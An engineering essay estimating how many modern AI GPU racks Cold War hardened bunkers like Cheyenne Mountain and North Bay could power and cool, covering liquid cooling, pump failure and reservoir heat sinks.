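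Route Fifty's *Computers, bodies warm up DOD's cold mountain*, from 1998, gives the best description of the cooling. The buildings then held 50 mainframes, 40 high-end workstations and more than 450 PCs, and about 1,500 people worked there. The rock is naturally 50 to 55 °F (10 to 13 °C), but the site had no furnaces or heaters. Heat from computers, compressors, other machinery and people kept the buildings at 70 to 72 °F. "For the most part all we do is cool the buildings," said Ben Borth, the deputy base civil engineer.

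The equipment in the mountain dated from several decades. Patton (1999), in *Going Ballistic!*, found Honeywell and Data General machines still using magnetic tape and core memory, alongside newer Sun computers and others from DEC. The work areas were at 72 °F, which Patton's guide also attributed to the computers.

Chillers supplied cold water to a mechanical room in each of the 15 buildings, where equipment used it to cool air. Vents called diffusers then delivered the air to the people and machines. Borth's staff knew roughly how much heat each building produced and set its airflow and air temperature to match.

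This worked well as long as the computers were spread evenly around a room. Borth said there was typically a problem when they stood together at one end, and poor circulation left some parts of a room hot and others cold. One end of a room could get too warm even when the building had plenty of cooling overall. These computers were all far less dense than an AI rack.

Borth also wrote that the old IBM mainframes had put out "tremendous quantities of heat", and that the temperature began to drop as desktop machines replaced them. The engineers had to slow the fans and adjust the diffusers to keep the rooms from getting too cold. Total heat had fallen, and it now came from hundreds of small sources instead of a few large ones. An AI rack would raise the total again and concentrate the heat in one place.

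By then, on a rough estimate, the computers needed only a small part of the cooling plant's capacity. If a PC and its monitor used 150 watts, a reasonable guess for the 1990s, 450 of them gave off about 70 kW, half as much as one GB300 rack. If each of the 50 mainframes gave off as much heat as the largest 3031, together they gave off 700 kW. With the workstations included, the total is still around 800 kW, the heat of six GB300 racks.

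### Sixty racks on paper

The chillers could handle far more than that. Route Fifty gives their capacity as 2,250 tons, or about 7.9 megawatts. That would be enough to cool about 60 racks at 132 kW each, or about 4,320 GPUs in all.

The "2,250 tons of air conditioning equipment" mentioned in the article almost certainly refers to cooling capacity, not weight. Chillers are normally rated in tons, and other military computer sites of the period had plants of a similar size. According to *STC Building 1003 Dedication* (1970), the support building at the Air Force's Satellite Test Center in California had two 650-ton chillers and two 600-ton chillers, for a total of 2,500 tons.

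The California plant also shows why the figure of 60 racks should not be taken literally. It had two main chilled-water pumps and a standby, each rated at 1,800 gallons per minute. If the water warmed by 10 °F, a common design value, the two main pumps could deliver only about 1,500 tons of cooling. Using all 2,500 tons of chiller capacity would have required the water to warm by nearly 17 °F. Part of that capacity was therefore probably a reserve to keep the site running when a unit broke down or needed maintenance. Cheyenne Mountain, which has to work through a nuclear attack, must have had some reserve as well.

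The bunker also has other things to cool. The 1,500 people alone gave off about 150 kW of heat, more than one GB300 rack does, and lights, pumps and communications equipment added to this. Roughton's *Beyond the Blast Doors* reports that in 2016 the site still housed an alternate command center for NORAD and more than a dozen defense agencies. An AI system could use only the cooling capacity that these tenants don't need.

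If a third of the chillers are spares and the existing occupants need 500 tons, 1,000 tons remain, or 3.5 megawatts, which is enough for 26 racks. Both assumptions are only illustrative, and the real number could easily be higher or lower. Age could also reduce it, because chillers lose capacity as their heat exchangers foul and their compressors wear.

C&E Museum lists six diesel generators of 1,750 kW each as the backup to the city's supply, for a total of 10.5 megawatts. With one held in reserve, 8.75 megawatts remain. Sixty racks would use 7.9 megawatts, and the remaining 0.8 megawatts would probably not be enough to run the racks' chillers, let alone the rest of the site.

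For a single rack, getting the cooling to the computers is a more serious problem than total cooling capacity. Shared equally among the 15 buildings, the full 2,250 tons would cool four racks in each, or little more than one per floor in a three-story building. The cooling would arrive as cold air from diffusers spread across the ceilings or walls. One GB300 rack would need less than 2 percent of the chillers' capacity but could still overheat, because the room's air system could not deliver 132 kW of cooling to one spot. Sending the chilled water to the rack instead of the diffusers would avoid this problem but would not increase the total capacity.

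The 2,250 tons and the count of computers are historical figures, now 28 years old. The generator figure has more recent support. Chavana, in *Airmen operate America's fortress*, an Air Force article written well after 1998, also gives six generators, at more than 1,700 kW each. Neither Chavana nor Roughton gives a chiller capacity, and no newer figure seems to be public. The Air Force may have replaced the chillers with larger or smaller ones since then.

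### A smaller site: North Bay

Canada put its SAGE computers in an underground bunker at North Bay, Ontario, that went into service in 1963. The bunker is smaller than Cheyenne Mountain but also had unwanted heat. C&E Museum's *North Bay, Ontario* explains that the builders installed heating boilers for the construction period and that nobody needed them once the site was operating. The electrical equipment heated the offices and the hot water instead.

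The bunker has a three-story building with 142,000 square feet (about 13,200 square meters) of usable floor. Six 750 kW diesel generators could supply 4.5 megawatts, less than half of Cheyenne Mountain's total. If all of that power had gone to computers spread evenly through the building, they would have drawn 340 watts per square meter. With one generator in reserve, the other five could power 28 GB300 racks, but only if everything else in the bunker, including the cooling, were off.

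The cooling water probably allows fewer racks. The planners chose North Bay partly because it had a large supply of water for the computer and generators, according to an account of the project on SMECC's website. Pumps brought in 1.6 million gallons a day from Trout Lake, and the water went back a few degrees warmer. Michigan Tech's *CFB North Bay* describes this system and gives the computer's power as one megawatt. If those are imperial gallons, the flow is about 84 kilograms per second. Warming that much water by 5 °C absorbs about 1.8 megawatts, the heat of 13 GB300 racks. People, lights and generators would need part of that cooling capacity, leaving enough for fewer than 13 racks. But 1.6 million gallons may only be what the site needed in normal use, and its pumps may have been able to deliver more.

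The site replaced its SAGE computer in the early 1980s with a far smaller one, which freed most of a floor and much of the megawatt the old machine had used. The North Bay figures are historical too. In 2004 Canada began building a command center on the surface to replace the bunker, and there seems to be no public information about the condition of the old pumps and generators.

A command post smaller than North Bay may have too little total power for an AI rack, whatever power density its computer room can support. A post whose only supply is one 100 kW generator can't run a GB300 rack at full power, however well it cools the room.

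## Taking heat out of the rack with air or liquid

A site with enough electricity for an AI rack still has to get the heat out of the cabinet. Written with its units, the equation for heat carried by a moving coolant gives the amount of air or water this takes:

heat (kW) = mass flow (kg/s) × specific heat (kJ per kg per °C) × temperature rise (°C)

A cubic meter of air weighs about 1.2 kg, and warming a kilogram of air by one degree takes about 1 kJ. If air enters a rack at 25 °C and leaves at 40 °C, each cubic meter carries off about 18 kJ. A liter of water weighs about 1 kg and takes about 4.2 kJ to warm by one degree, so a liter that warms by 10 °C carries off about 42 kJ. For the same temperature rise, a liter of water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as a liter of air.

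| Load | Coolant and temperature rise | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kW, an ordinary server rack | Air, 15 °C | 0.28 cubic meters per second |
| 132 kW, a GB200 rack if air did all the cooling | Air, 15 °C | 7.3 cubic meters per second |
| 17 kW, the part of a GB200 rack's heat that does go to air | Air, 15 °C | 0.94 cubic meters per second |
| 115 kW, the part that goes to liquid | Water, 10 °C | 165 liters per minute |
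| 227 kW, a Vera Rubin rack at its highest setting | Water, 10 °C | 326 liters per minute |

A pipe about 5 centimeters across can carry 165 liters of coolant per minute at a moderate speed, and a pump drawing roughly 1 kW can circulate it.

### Where air cooling stops being practical

At 7.3 cubic meters per second, one rack would draw in all the air in a 300-cubic-meter room every 41 seconds. The front of the rack is about 0.6 meters wide and 2.2 meters high, so the air would average 5.5 meters per second (12 miles per hour) even if the front were completely open. Connectors and tray faces block much of the front, so the air would move even faster.

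Getting that much air to the rack is harder. Many old computer rooms deliver cold air through the space under a raised floor, which IBM wanted to be 12 inches high. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers noted that scarce vertical space underground limits the height of these floors, and warned designers to keep cable bundles from blocking the air. If the air for a 132 kW rack arrived through a two-meter-wide strip of 12-inch floor, it would have to move at 12 meters per second, and air at that speed tends to shoot past the openings it is supposed to rise through. The air for a 5 kW rack would move through the same strip at less than half a meter per second.

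A separate duct for the 132 kW rack would also have to be big. The Corps classes duct systems above 2,000 feet per minute (10 meters per second) as high-velocity. At that speed, the duct would need to be 85 centimeters square, compared with 17 centimeters square for the 5 kW rack.

Fan power makes it impractical to cool a dense rack by simply pushing more air through the same duct. A fan's power depends on the airflow multiplied by the pressure it works against, and in a given duct the pressure rises roughly with the square of the airflow, so the power rises roughly with the cube. A 132 kW rack needs about 26 times as much air as a 5 kW one. If 50 watts of fan power were enough for the smaller rack, pushing 26 times as much air through the same duct would take about 18,000 times the power, or about 900 kW. Even a properly sized high-velocity system uses a lot of power. The Corps gives typical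 pressures of 6 to 10 inches of water for such systems, at which fans that are 60 percent efficient would use 18 to 30 kW to supply the one rack. Nearly all of that power would end up as more heat.

The power of each chip also limits air cooling. Butler, in *The Cooling Supplement*, writes that air cooling becomes increasingly difficult at around 700 watts per chip, the maximum for NVIDIA's H100. The GPUs in the GB200 go up to 1,200 watts and those in the GB300 to 1,400. "Once the watts per chip crossed a certain level, liquid cooling became mandatory," Richard Whitmore, who runs Motivair, a company that sells liquid cooling, told Business Today. The heat and size of a GB200 compute tray support his claim. Its four GPUs at 1,200 watts each and two CPUs at 300 watts each give off 5.4 kW, more than the most common kind of server rack gives off in total. The tray is only about 44 millimeters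 high, which leaves no room for the tall metal fins that an air-cooled chip of this power would need.

In the Uptime Institute report *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, Davis and Bizo (2023) class racks above 20 kW as high power and warn that cooling them with air can be costly or technically impractical. NVIDIA also says that data centers once ran at 20 kW per rack. Air-cooled racks of H100 servers reach 40 to 60 kW, but generally in rooms designed for them. In an old room with a shallow raised floor full of cables, the practical limit for air cooling is probably 20 kW per rack or less.

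### From the cold plate to the facility water

With direct liquid cooling, the heat first goes into a *cold plate*, a flat metal block with narrow channels inside, which sits on the chip where the fins would otherwise be. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) uses a simple relation to estimate how hot the chip gets:

chip temperature = coolant supply temperature + heat × thermal resistance

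Thermal resistance is the number of degrees each watt adds to the temperature difference between the chip and the coolant. It covers everything between them, including the chip's packaging and the paste under the plate, and depends on how fast the coolant flows. If a chip has to slow down at 80 °C, a 1,200-watt GPU with coolant arriving at 45 °C can be only 35 °C warmer than the coolant, so each watt may add no more than 0.029 °C. Coolant at 25 °C would raise that limit to 0.046 °C. An old site with spare cold water therefore has more margin than it would with the hottest permitted coolant.

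The order in which the coolant passes the chips also matters. In the cold plate simulated in *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (2026), the coolant passes over the GPUs before the CPU, because GPUs usually have less room to warm up.

The liquid flows from the cold plates out of the tray through a *quick disconnect*, a coupling with valves that close when its halves separate. The server maker QCT (2025) describes the GB200's couplings as "blind-mate", meaning they connect automatically when the tray slides into the rack. The couplings join the tray to the rack's manifolds. Lenovo sells these manifolds with connections at the top or the bottom, so a room with a very shallow raised floor could have its pipes overhead.

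QCT gives a maximum coolant flow of 130 liters per minute for a GB200 rack. The coolant may enter at up to 45 °C and return at up to 65 °C. At 130 liters per minute, water carrying 115 kW warms by about 13 °C, so the slightly higher flow in the table, 165 liters per minute, would give a slightly smaller rise.

A hose connects the manifold to the rest of the cooling system. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) suggests the coupling at the end of this hose as a natural place for the data center's responsibility to end and the customer's to begin. With air cooling, this boundary hardly needs defining, because the building supplies cold air in front of the rack and the computer's own fans move it through the computer.

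The hose leads to the coolant distribution unit (CDU), where the rack's coolant and the facility water flow on opposite sides of thin metal walls. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, recommends a CDU to keep the two liquids separate, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*. The CDU also controls the coolant's flow, pressure and temperature. At an old site with very cold chilled water, it can keep the coolant above the room's dew point so that condensation doesn't drip from the pipes onto the electronics.

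A CDU can fit inside the rack. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* lists a 250 kW unit that takes up the space of four trays, or a freestanding 1.3 MW unit that can handle the liquid-cooled share of the heat from 11 racks. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists a 200 kW unit with a 4 °C *approach temperature*, meaning that the coolant going to the rack is only 4 °C warmer than the incoming facility water. A rack that accepts coolant at 45 °C could then run on facility water at 41 °C.

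### The heat that stays in the air

The GB200 rack uses both liquid and air cooling. Of its 132 kW, HPE sends 115 kW to liquid and 17 kW to air. Cold plates cover the GPUs, CPUs and switch chips, which give off most of the heat. QCT lists the drives and network cards among the parts that fans still cool. These parts each give off little heat and are spread around the tray, so fitting a plate to every one would cost a lot for little gain. Davis and Bizo's rule of thumb is that cold plates take 70 to 80 percent of a server's heat, which they attribute to economics rather than a technical limit. The GB200's share is higher, at 87 percent.

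Even when connected to a water loop, a GB200 rack releases 17 kW into the air. That is three or four times the total heat from the most common server rack, and more than an entire IBM 3031 mainframe released into its room. Removing it takes nearly five tons of refrigeration and almost a cubic meter of air per second, delivered to one cabinet. A room that can do this for one rack may not be able to do it for several. Seven GB200 racks release 119 kW into the air, nearly the total heat output of one such rack. An old room's air conditioning therefore still limits how many liquid-cooled racks it can hold.

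Published figures for how much heat the GB300 rack releases to air vary slightly. Lenovo's product guide gives about 10 percent of 135 kW, or 13.5 kW, while Lenovo's interactive model of the same rack gives 18 kW to air and 118 kW to liquid. The 4.5 kW difference would be negligible in a new AI data center, but it equals the heat from a server rack in an old room, so it's safer to plan for 18 kW.

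Fan noise is a nuisance in a bunker. Each GB300 compute tray has eight fans, so the rack's 18 trays hold 144, spinning at up to 34,000 revolutions per minute. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* reports that fans in traditional data centers produce 85 decibels or more, enough to require ear protection. The Corps considered noise a major concern in closely occupied structures, where people may have to live close to the machines.

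Vera Rubin has no fans. NVIDIA redesigned the trays so that liquid cools every component, and removed the internal hoses and cables. The coolant can enter at 45 °C and, according to Business Today, leaves at about 55 °C. Coolant this warm makes it easier to release the heat outdoors or store it in a sealed site's reservoir. The room's pipes now have to carry the concentrated heat instead of its air, and at 227 kW and a 10 °C rise, the rack needs about twice the flow of a GB200.

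A rack with "100% liquid cooling" still releases some heat into the room. A cabinet full of liquid at 45 to 55 °C gives off perhaps a kilowatt or two, depending on its insulation. The storage and management racks that accompany the GPU racks may also need cold air. But a room with enough cold air for only one GB200 rack might hold several Vera Rubin racks, provided the site could supply the water and power.

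### Coolant quality and leaks

The channels in a cold plate are narrow, so dirt that would pass harmlessly through an air conditioner's coil can block them. This dirt is usually rust, bacterial slime or grit left over from construction. Lenovo's rules for another liquid-cooled server, the SC777 V4, for example, require the first fill to be very pure water, such as demineralized or distilled water, with fewer than 100 colony-forming units of bacteria per milliliter. The water must pass through a 50-micron filter, finer than the width of most human hairs, and the operator must treat it against corrosion and microbes. Lenovo's warranty on the affected parts requires the water to be kept in that condition for the life of the system.

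NVIDIA specifies a coolant of 75 percent water and 25 percent propylene glycol for Rubin. Propylene glycol is an antifreeze, and at this concentration it also inhibits bacterial growth. The mixture carries about 5 percent less heat per liter than plain water, so it needs a slightly higher flow rate.

StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 flags four ways direct-to-chip cooling loops go wrong* describes a 2026 bulletin from ASHRAE's data center committee. After a loop is filled under vacuum, the committee recommends sending samples to a laboratory to check that the water and glycol are still evenly mixed. The loop also needs vents to release air, because bubbles displace coolant. The committee advises capping any automatic vents or closing them off with a valve once the loop is free of air. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) also recommends flushing the loop thoroughly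 before the first fill and checking the coolant regularly afterwards. A remote bunker would need someone on site with the training and supplies to do this work.

The CDU limits how much of an old site's plumbing has to meet these standards, because only the short loop between the CDU and the racks has to be nearly spotless. Rusty fifty-year-old steel pipes are unsuitable for feeding cold plates directly, but they can still carry facility water if the flow is sufficient and the heat exchanger has a strainer in front of it.

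Leaks are the other worry, since treated water conducts electricity and the trays carry 50-volt power. QCT's cooling unit for the GB200 has two leak sensors, along with sensors for coolant level, pressure and temperature. A drop in level or pressure can reveal a leak that hasn't reached the leak sensors. Lenovo's rack can report which of its 27 trays is leaking, so an operator can isolate that tray.

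Some systems avoid the electrical danger with a *dielectric* fluid, one that doesn't conduct electricity. Davis and Bizo note that these fluids carry less heat than water, so they need a higher flow in normal running and leave less time to react when a pump fails. A fluid that boils in the cold plate is an exception, because it can keep absorbing heat without a pump until the liquid in the plate has boiled away.

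### When the pumps stop

The time between losing cooling and losing the computers is called *ride-through time*. With air cooling, it is usually minutes. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research proposals due in December 2025, gives a calculated time constant of 5 to 10 minutes for air-cooled servers. The time constant is roughly how long a server takes to get two-thirds of the way to its new temperature. In experiments with liquid cooling, servers running at full load began to slow themselves down about 30 seconds after the flow stopped.

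Those servers had a thermal design power of up to 160 watts. ASHRAE knew of no published data on how fast coolant temperatures may safely rise in systems with today's high-density processors, and it wanted tests of chips that draw several times as much power. The 30 seconds is therefore best treated as an upper limit for a GB200.

Published estimates for newer hardware range from under a second to about a minute. The short one comes from Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection*, which warns that a high-power chip can hit its thermal limit in less than a second after the pumps lose power. Vertiv sells backup power. The long one comes from *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), where the calculation divides a unit's heat by the amount of heat needed to warm it:

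warming rate = heat ÷ (mass × specific heat)

With no cooling, a 5 kW unit weighing 25 kg, with an average specific heat of 500 joules per kilogram per degree, warms by 0.4 °C per second and exceeds a 25 °C margin in about a minute. These figures come from a paper about computers in orbit, but they fit equipment in a rack on Earth quite well. Lenovo's GB300 compute tray weighs 29 kg, and its GPUs and CPUs give off about 6 kW.

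The estimates differ mainly in how much metal they assume absorbs the heat. The orbital calculation spreads it over the whole unit, but in a real tray the heat starts in a few chips and takes time to reach the rest. If a 1,200-watt GPU heated only its cold plate, and the plate contained a kilogram of copper, the plate would warm by about 3 °C per second and use up the same margin in 8 seconds. The silicon alone weighs only grams and would use up the margin in a fraction of a second, but only if the cold plate absorbed almost no heat. If the coolant stops completely at full load, the most likely range seems to be about 5 to 30 seconds. SAGE crews had 60 seconds to restore their chilled air.

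The chips slow down and then switch off to prevent damage from overheating. Vertiv notes that memory, power regulators and drives may lack the same protection, so heat can keep building up around them. The orbital paper calls for cutting the power within a few seconds at most, because moving the work to other machines takes too long to save the hardware.

The severity of a cooling failure depends on which loop stops. If the facility water fails but the CDU keeps pumping, the rack's coolant still circulates and warms gradually. A tank of water in the loop can then delay overheating. If the stored water can warm by 10 °C, each minute of full cooling for a GB200 rack takes about 165 liters, so three minutes takes about half a cubic meter. ASHRAE plans to test tanks sized for one, two and three minutes. If the CDU's own pumps stop, the tank doesn't help, because nothing moves its water to the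 chips.

For this reason, CDUs usually have at least two pumps, and ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, says data centers typically install one more CDU than they need. In earlier tests, losing part of the flow was much less serious than losing all of it. But a spare pump is useless if it is on the same circuit that lost power, and ASHRAE warns that pumps and chillers often have no battery backup. It says the existing backup cooling in US data centers, probably worth hundreds of billions of dollars, is likely too slow to save liquid-cooled machines.

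An old hardened site has the same weakness whenever it switches from the public grid to its own diesels. A ten-second gap while the engines start would hardly warm an air-cooled room, but it could shut down every AI rack in the building unless batteries kept the CDU pumps running. The heat that a rack releases into the air causes trouble more slowly. In a 300-cubic-meter room, 17 kW takes about three minutes to warm the air by 15 °F.

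### Water-cooled computers in the Army's manuals

The Corps covered water-cooled computers in its 1986 manual for hardened Cold War installations. According to the manual, some computers on the market needed water to remove part or all of the heat from their cabinets. The water circulating inside was almost always distilled or demineralized, and it passed its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger. The exchanger was either in the computer itself or in a central unit that supplied several cabinets and did the same job as a CDU.

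To deal with leaks, the Corps also recommended detectors under the computer floor, and local and remote monitoring of water flow, pressure and temperature for every cabinet. Some systems kept the water below atmospheric pressure as it passed through the electronics, so a hole in a pipe would let air in instead of water out. This limits the pressure available to drive the water through the loop. Atmospheric pressure is only about 100 kilopascals, and the loop can't use all of that because water at 65 °C boils below about 25 kilopascals. The narrow channels and high flows of an AI rack use up much of the remaining pressure.

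Three years earlier, the Department of the Army had urged "maximum use of direct liquid cooling of equipment" in superhard sites. Its examples included air compressors, gearboxes, radio transmitter tubes and high-power solid-state devices, but not computers. The reasoning applies to computers too. Cooling a room's air takes fairly cold water, so a reservoir that has warmed a little can no longer do it without refrigeration, though it could still cool a hot machine directly. The Department also wanted designers to remove heat from equipment at the source wherever possible, to save power and reservoir capacity.

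None of this proves that a particular bunker had water-cooled computers. Most Cold War machines used air, and a manual describes what engineers should do, which may differ from what they built. But water cooling was fairly common outside bunkers. Davis and Bizo date the first water-cooled computers to the 1960s and describe a large installed base of mainframes with water-filled cold plates. The IBM 3032, much like the GB200, used both water and air. It released 15 kW into the air, and a room that could remove that heat could remove nearly all the heat a GB200 releases into the air.

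The GB200 puts almost six times as much heat into its liquid as the 3032 did, and from one cabinet rather than several. At a 10 °C rise, the 3032's 20 kW of water-cooled heat would need about 29 liters per minute, compared with 165 for the GB200 and 326 for Vera Rubin. Old pipes sized for a mainframe would probably be too narrow for even one AI rack. The need for pure water is not new, but the coolant must now be kept clean enough for much finer channels, and its glycol mixture has to be tested.

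The old mainframes may have suited a bunker better in one respect, because their cooling was designed for work that couldn't stop. Davis and Bizo write that the mainframes' cold-plate systems had spare components for this reason. Many of the liquid-cooling products on sale in 2023 came from scientific computing, where a failed job can run again, and often an operator could not repair one part of the system without shutting down the computers. There was also no agreed standard for building a liquid-cooled system that could survive a failure. For critical pumping, the Corps wanted either two pumps that could each carry the full load or three that could each carry half. A command center would have to require the same of its AI supplier.

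## Getting heat out of the site, open or sealed

After water carries a rack's heat away from the CDU, an open site can release the heat to the outside air for years. A sealed site has to put it into stored water, which warms until it can no longer cool anything. A 132 kW rack adds about 3.2 megawatt-hours (MWh) of heat a day.

### Towers and radiators

A cooling tower sprays warm water into a stream of air. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat from the rest, which goes back to the racks. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes roughly 2,400 kJ, almost 60 times as much heat as warming it by 10 °C, so a tower removes a lot of heat for the water it uses. The Department of the Army allows for about 55 cubic feet, or 411 US gallons, of water per MWh of heat removed. At that rate, one 132 kW rack would need about 1,300 gallons a day.

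A radiator passes the warm water through finned tubes while fans blow air across them. It consumes no water, so unless it is damaged, it can run as long as the site has fuel. But it needs about twice as much air as a tower, and it can't cool the water below the outside air temperature. The Department generally preferred towers, which typically supply water below 85 °F (29 °C) and so reduce the load on the chillers.

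That preference made sense when room air carried most of the heat. A GB200 rack accepts coolant at 45 °C, so it can run on facility water at 41 °C. On a 35 °C day, a large enough radiator can cool the water to that temperature without a chiller and without consuming any water. It couldn't do so on summer afternoons in the Emirates when the air passes 45 °C.

Bombs can easily wreck ordinary cooling towers and radiators on the surface. For hardened sites, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers describes cylindrical towers of reinforced concrete, built on the surface or below ground level. Designers also had to stop the blast wave from spinning the fans too fast. Radiators could go in buried vaults, with debris shields, dirt traps and blast closures on the air ducts.

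A buried tower or radiator still needs a lot of outside air. *Engineering Manual for Protective Construction* (Peavy, Robinson and Dill, 1958) gives a diesel generator's air requirement as 2.4 cubic feet per minute for each kilowatt of electricity. Generating 132 kW would take about 0.15 cubic meters per second, which fits through a pipe 14 centimeters across at 10 meters per second. According to the Department, cooling takes on the order of 50 times as much air as the engines burn with towers, and 100 times as much with radiators. For one rack, that is 7.5 or 15 cubic meters per second. At the same air speed, the tower would need a duct about 87 centimeters square and the radiator one about 1.2 meters square. Each would also need a duct of similar size to let the air out.

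Ten racks on radiators would need an air intake of about 15 square meters. A designer would have to protect all of it against blast, and valves and dust traps add resistance to the airflow. The Department warns that fan power quickly becomes the largest extra electrical load once this resistance exceeds about 5 inches of water. At that pressure, fans with 60 percent efficiency would use about 31 kW per rack with a radiator, or 16 kW with a tower. The Corps says that fans at half speed give at least half the cooling for 20 percent of the power, so an oversized radiator with slower fans could save electricity.

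In the Corps' design, operators stop the tower fans during an attack and draw cold water from a hardened tank instead. Afterwards they flush dust and fallout from the towers with water from the same tank and pump the dirt outside. The towers then go back into service with filters that catch particles larger than 2 microns. The tank must hold enough water for cooling, for flushing, and for replacing what the towers evaporate until the emergency ends. Hardened wells can supply the replacement water instead if the site has good aquifers, preferably two fed from different directions.

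This works for nominally hardened sites. At moderately hardened ones, the Department recommends admitting outside air only for the people and the engines. About 20 percent of the waste heat can then leave in the engine exhaust, and the rest goes into the heat sink. A superhard site has to keep all of its waste heat inside.

### How much water a sealed rack needs

The Department gives a simple rule for sizing a reservoir that absorbs heat by getting warmer:

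reservoir volume (cubic feet per MWh of heat) ≈ 57,000 ÷ temperature rise (°F)

The rule follows from the definition of the BTU, the heat that warms one pound of water by 1 °F. One MWh is 3.41 million BTU, and a cubic foot of cool water weighs 62.4 pounds, so one MWh warms about 54,700 cubic feet of water by 1 °F. The Department's figure of 57,000 is about 4 percent higher, perhaps because hot water is less dense.

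A 132 kW rack running for 10 days gives off 31.7 MWh of heat. If the reservoir water warms from 52 to 100 °F (11 to 38 °C), absorbing each MWh takes 1,188 cubic feet of water. The reservoir must therefore hold about 37,600 cubic feet, or 281,000 gallons, enough to fill a cube a little over 10 meters on each side. A cooling tower would evaporate less than a twentieth as much water to remove the same heat.

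| Running time for one 132 kW rack | Stored water, warming from 52 to 100 °F | Water evaporated by a tower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,200 gallons | 54 gallons |
| 1 day | 28,000 gallons | 1,300 gallons |
| 10 days | 281,000 gallons | 13,000 gallons |
| 30 days | 844,000 gallons | 39,000 gallons |

A site that has to close for only a few hours could therefore manage with a modest tank. The Corps expected the attack period to last from minutes to days.

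The 10 days and the two temperatures come from a worked example in the Corps' 1986 manual, in which a whole underground installation gives off 2 million BTU per hour (586 kW), about as much heat as 4.4 GB200 racks. The load is illustrative, but it gives an idea of the scale the engineers had in mind.

The upper limit of 100 °F was chosen to suit chillers, which release their heat into the reservoir. The Corps says they can take water at up to 100 or 110 °F before they lose efficiency and risk damage. The limit also suits a GB200 rack, since water at 100 °F can still cool the rack's liquid loop directly, though not the air around the rack.

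A real reservoir needs to be somewhat larger than the rule suggests, because the warm water returned to it mixes with the remaining cold water. The Department assumed a heat sink would deliver 90 percent of its theoretical capacity, which raises the requirement for the 10-day example to about 313,000 gallons. To limit mixing, Peavy and colleagues advised drawing water from the bottom of the reservoir and returning it at the top, where the warmest water tends to stay.

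### Cheyenne Mountain's reservoirs

Cheyenne Mountain stores its water in reservoirs cut into the rock, but published figures for their size differ by more than a factor of three. NORAD's fact sheet *Cheyenne Mountain Complex* (2013, updated October 2023) gives no size for them. The closest to an official figure is in *Touring CMAFS an eye-opening experience*, an article by Jensen, an Air Force public affairs writer. Jensen describes one reservoir each for diesel fuel, drinking water and industrial water, which together hold more than 4.5 million gallons and serve partly as cooling systems.

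The Military Communications and Electronics Museum's *Pinetree Line Miscellaneous*, last updated in 2005, lists three industrial reservoirs and one for drinking water. It says "all four" can store 1.5 million gallons, which could mean in total or each. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Cheyenne Mountain Air Force Station (NORAD), Colorado* gives six million gallons of stored water, which would fit 1.5 million per reservoir, or 4.5 million gallons of industrial water. Military Wiki, which volunteers write, puts the industrial water higher, at over 5.3 million gallons. Denver7's *13 secrets of NORAD Combat Operations Center and Cheyenne Mountain* also counts three industrial lakes and says their water could be part of a backup heating and cooling system in wartime.

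The site most likely holds about 4.5 million gallons of industrial water, though no official source confirms the figure. Warming that much water from 52 to 100 °F would absorb about 507 MWh. The starting temperature is realistic, since Route Fifty reports that the natural rock is at 50 to 55 °F. Over 10 days, 507 MWh is an average of 2,110 kW, the heat from 16 racks of 132 kW each. With only 1.5 million gallons, the water could absorb the heat from five racks over the same period. The 60 racks that the site's chillers could in theory cool would warm the full 4.5 million gallons to 100 °F in less than three days.

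The bunker's other equipment and its occupants would also need part of this storage. If their heat load were 500 tons, the illustrative figure used earlier for the existing load, they would take up 1,760 of the 2,110 kW. The remainder would cool fewer than three racks for 10 days. Operators could presumably switch off much of the other equipment during an attack, so the actual number of racks might be higher.

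Springs inside the mountain could help cool the site. The Military Communications and Electronics Museum says 30,000 to 120,000 gallons flow into the reservoirs, presumably per day. If the site used this water once and drained it at 100 °F, it could cool one to four racks for as long as the springs flowed and the drain stayed open. Evaporating just 30,000 gallons a day in cooling towers would remove the heat of 23 racks, but only while the towers could run.

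### What the rock absorbs

The Department's rule leaves out the heat that the rock around a reservoir absorbs as the water warms. Peavy and colleagues calculated this heat in the 1958 version of the 10-day example, using a load of 2 million BTU per hour and tunnels of three sizes. They assumed rock that conducts heat about as well as the greenstone of the Virginia mountains.

| Tunnel cross-section | Length | Volume of water | Share of heat absorbed by rock |
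|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 feet | 491 feet | 110,475 cubic feet | 31 percent |
| 20 × 20 feet | 302 feet | 120,800 cubic feet | 25 percent |
| 20 × 30 feet | 210 feet | 126,000 cubic feet | 21 percent |

Without the rock to absorb heat, the site would need about 160,000 cubic feet of water. The narrowest tunnel saves the most water because it has the most wall area per gallon. One GB200 rack would need 68 feet of the 20-foot-square tunnel, which would hold about 203,000 gallons, compared with 281,000 gallons under the Department's rule.

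The rock's share also grows with time, from 20 percent over 6 days to 28 percent over 14 days in tunnels of this width. Running fewer racks therefore extends endurance more than proportionally. Peavy and colleagues found that a reservoir able to absorb 2 million BTU per hour for 6 days could absorb half that rate for 13.8 days. A commander who shut down half the racks at the start would gain almost two days beyond the 12 days expected from doubling.

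If the rock at Cheyenne Mountain absorbed the same share of the heat as in these tunnels, the 4.5 million gallons would cool 20 to 23 racks instead of 16 for 10 days. The gain would be smaller if the reservoirs are wider than the tunnels. The rock also stays warm after the emergency, so the site may need a lot of time and cold water to get ready for the next one.

Rock around the rooms absorbs heat too. Peavy and colleagues considered a bare chamber about 200 feet long, 17 feet wide and 10 feet high, in rock at 50 °F. Warming its air to 75 °F in 20 days took a steady 21 kW. After a year at that temperature, the rock was absorbing only about 8 kW. For the first few weeks, the rock in such a chamber could absorb all 17 kW that a GB200 rack releases into the air. A month-long test might therefore show no problem in a room that would overheat within the year.

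### The cave that overheated

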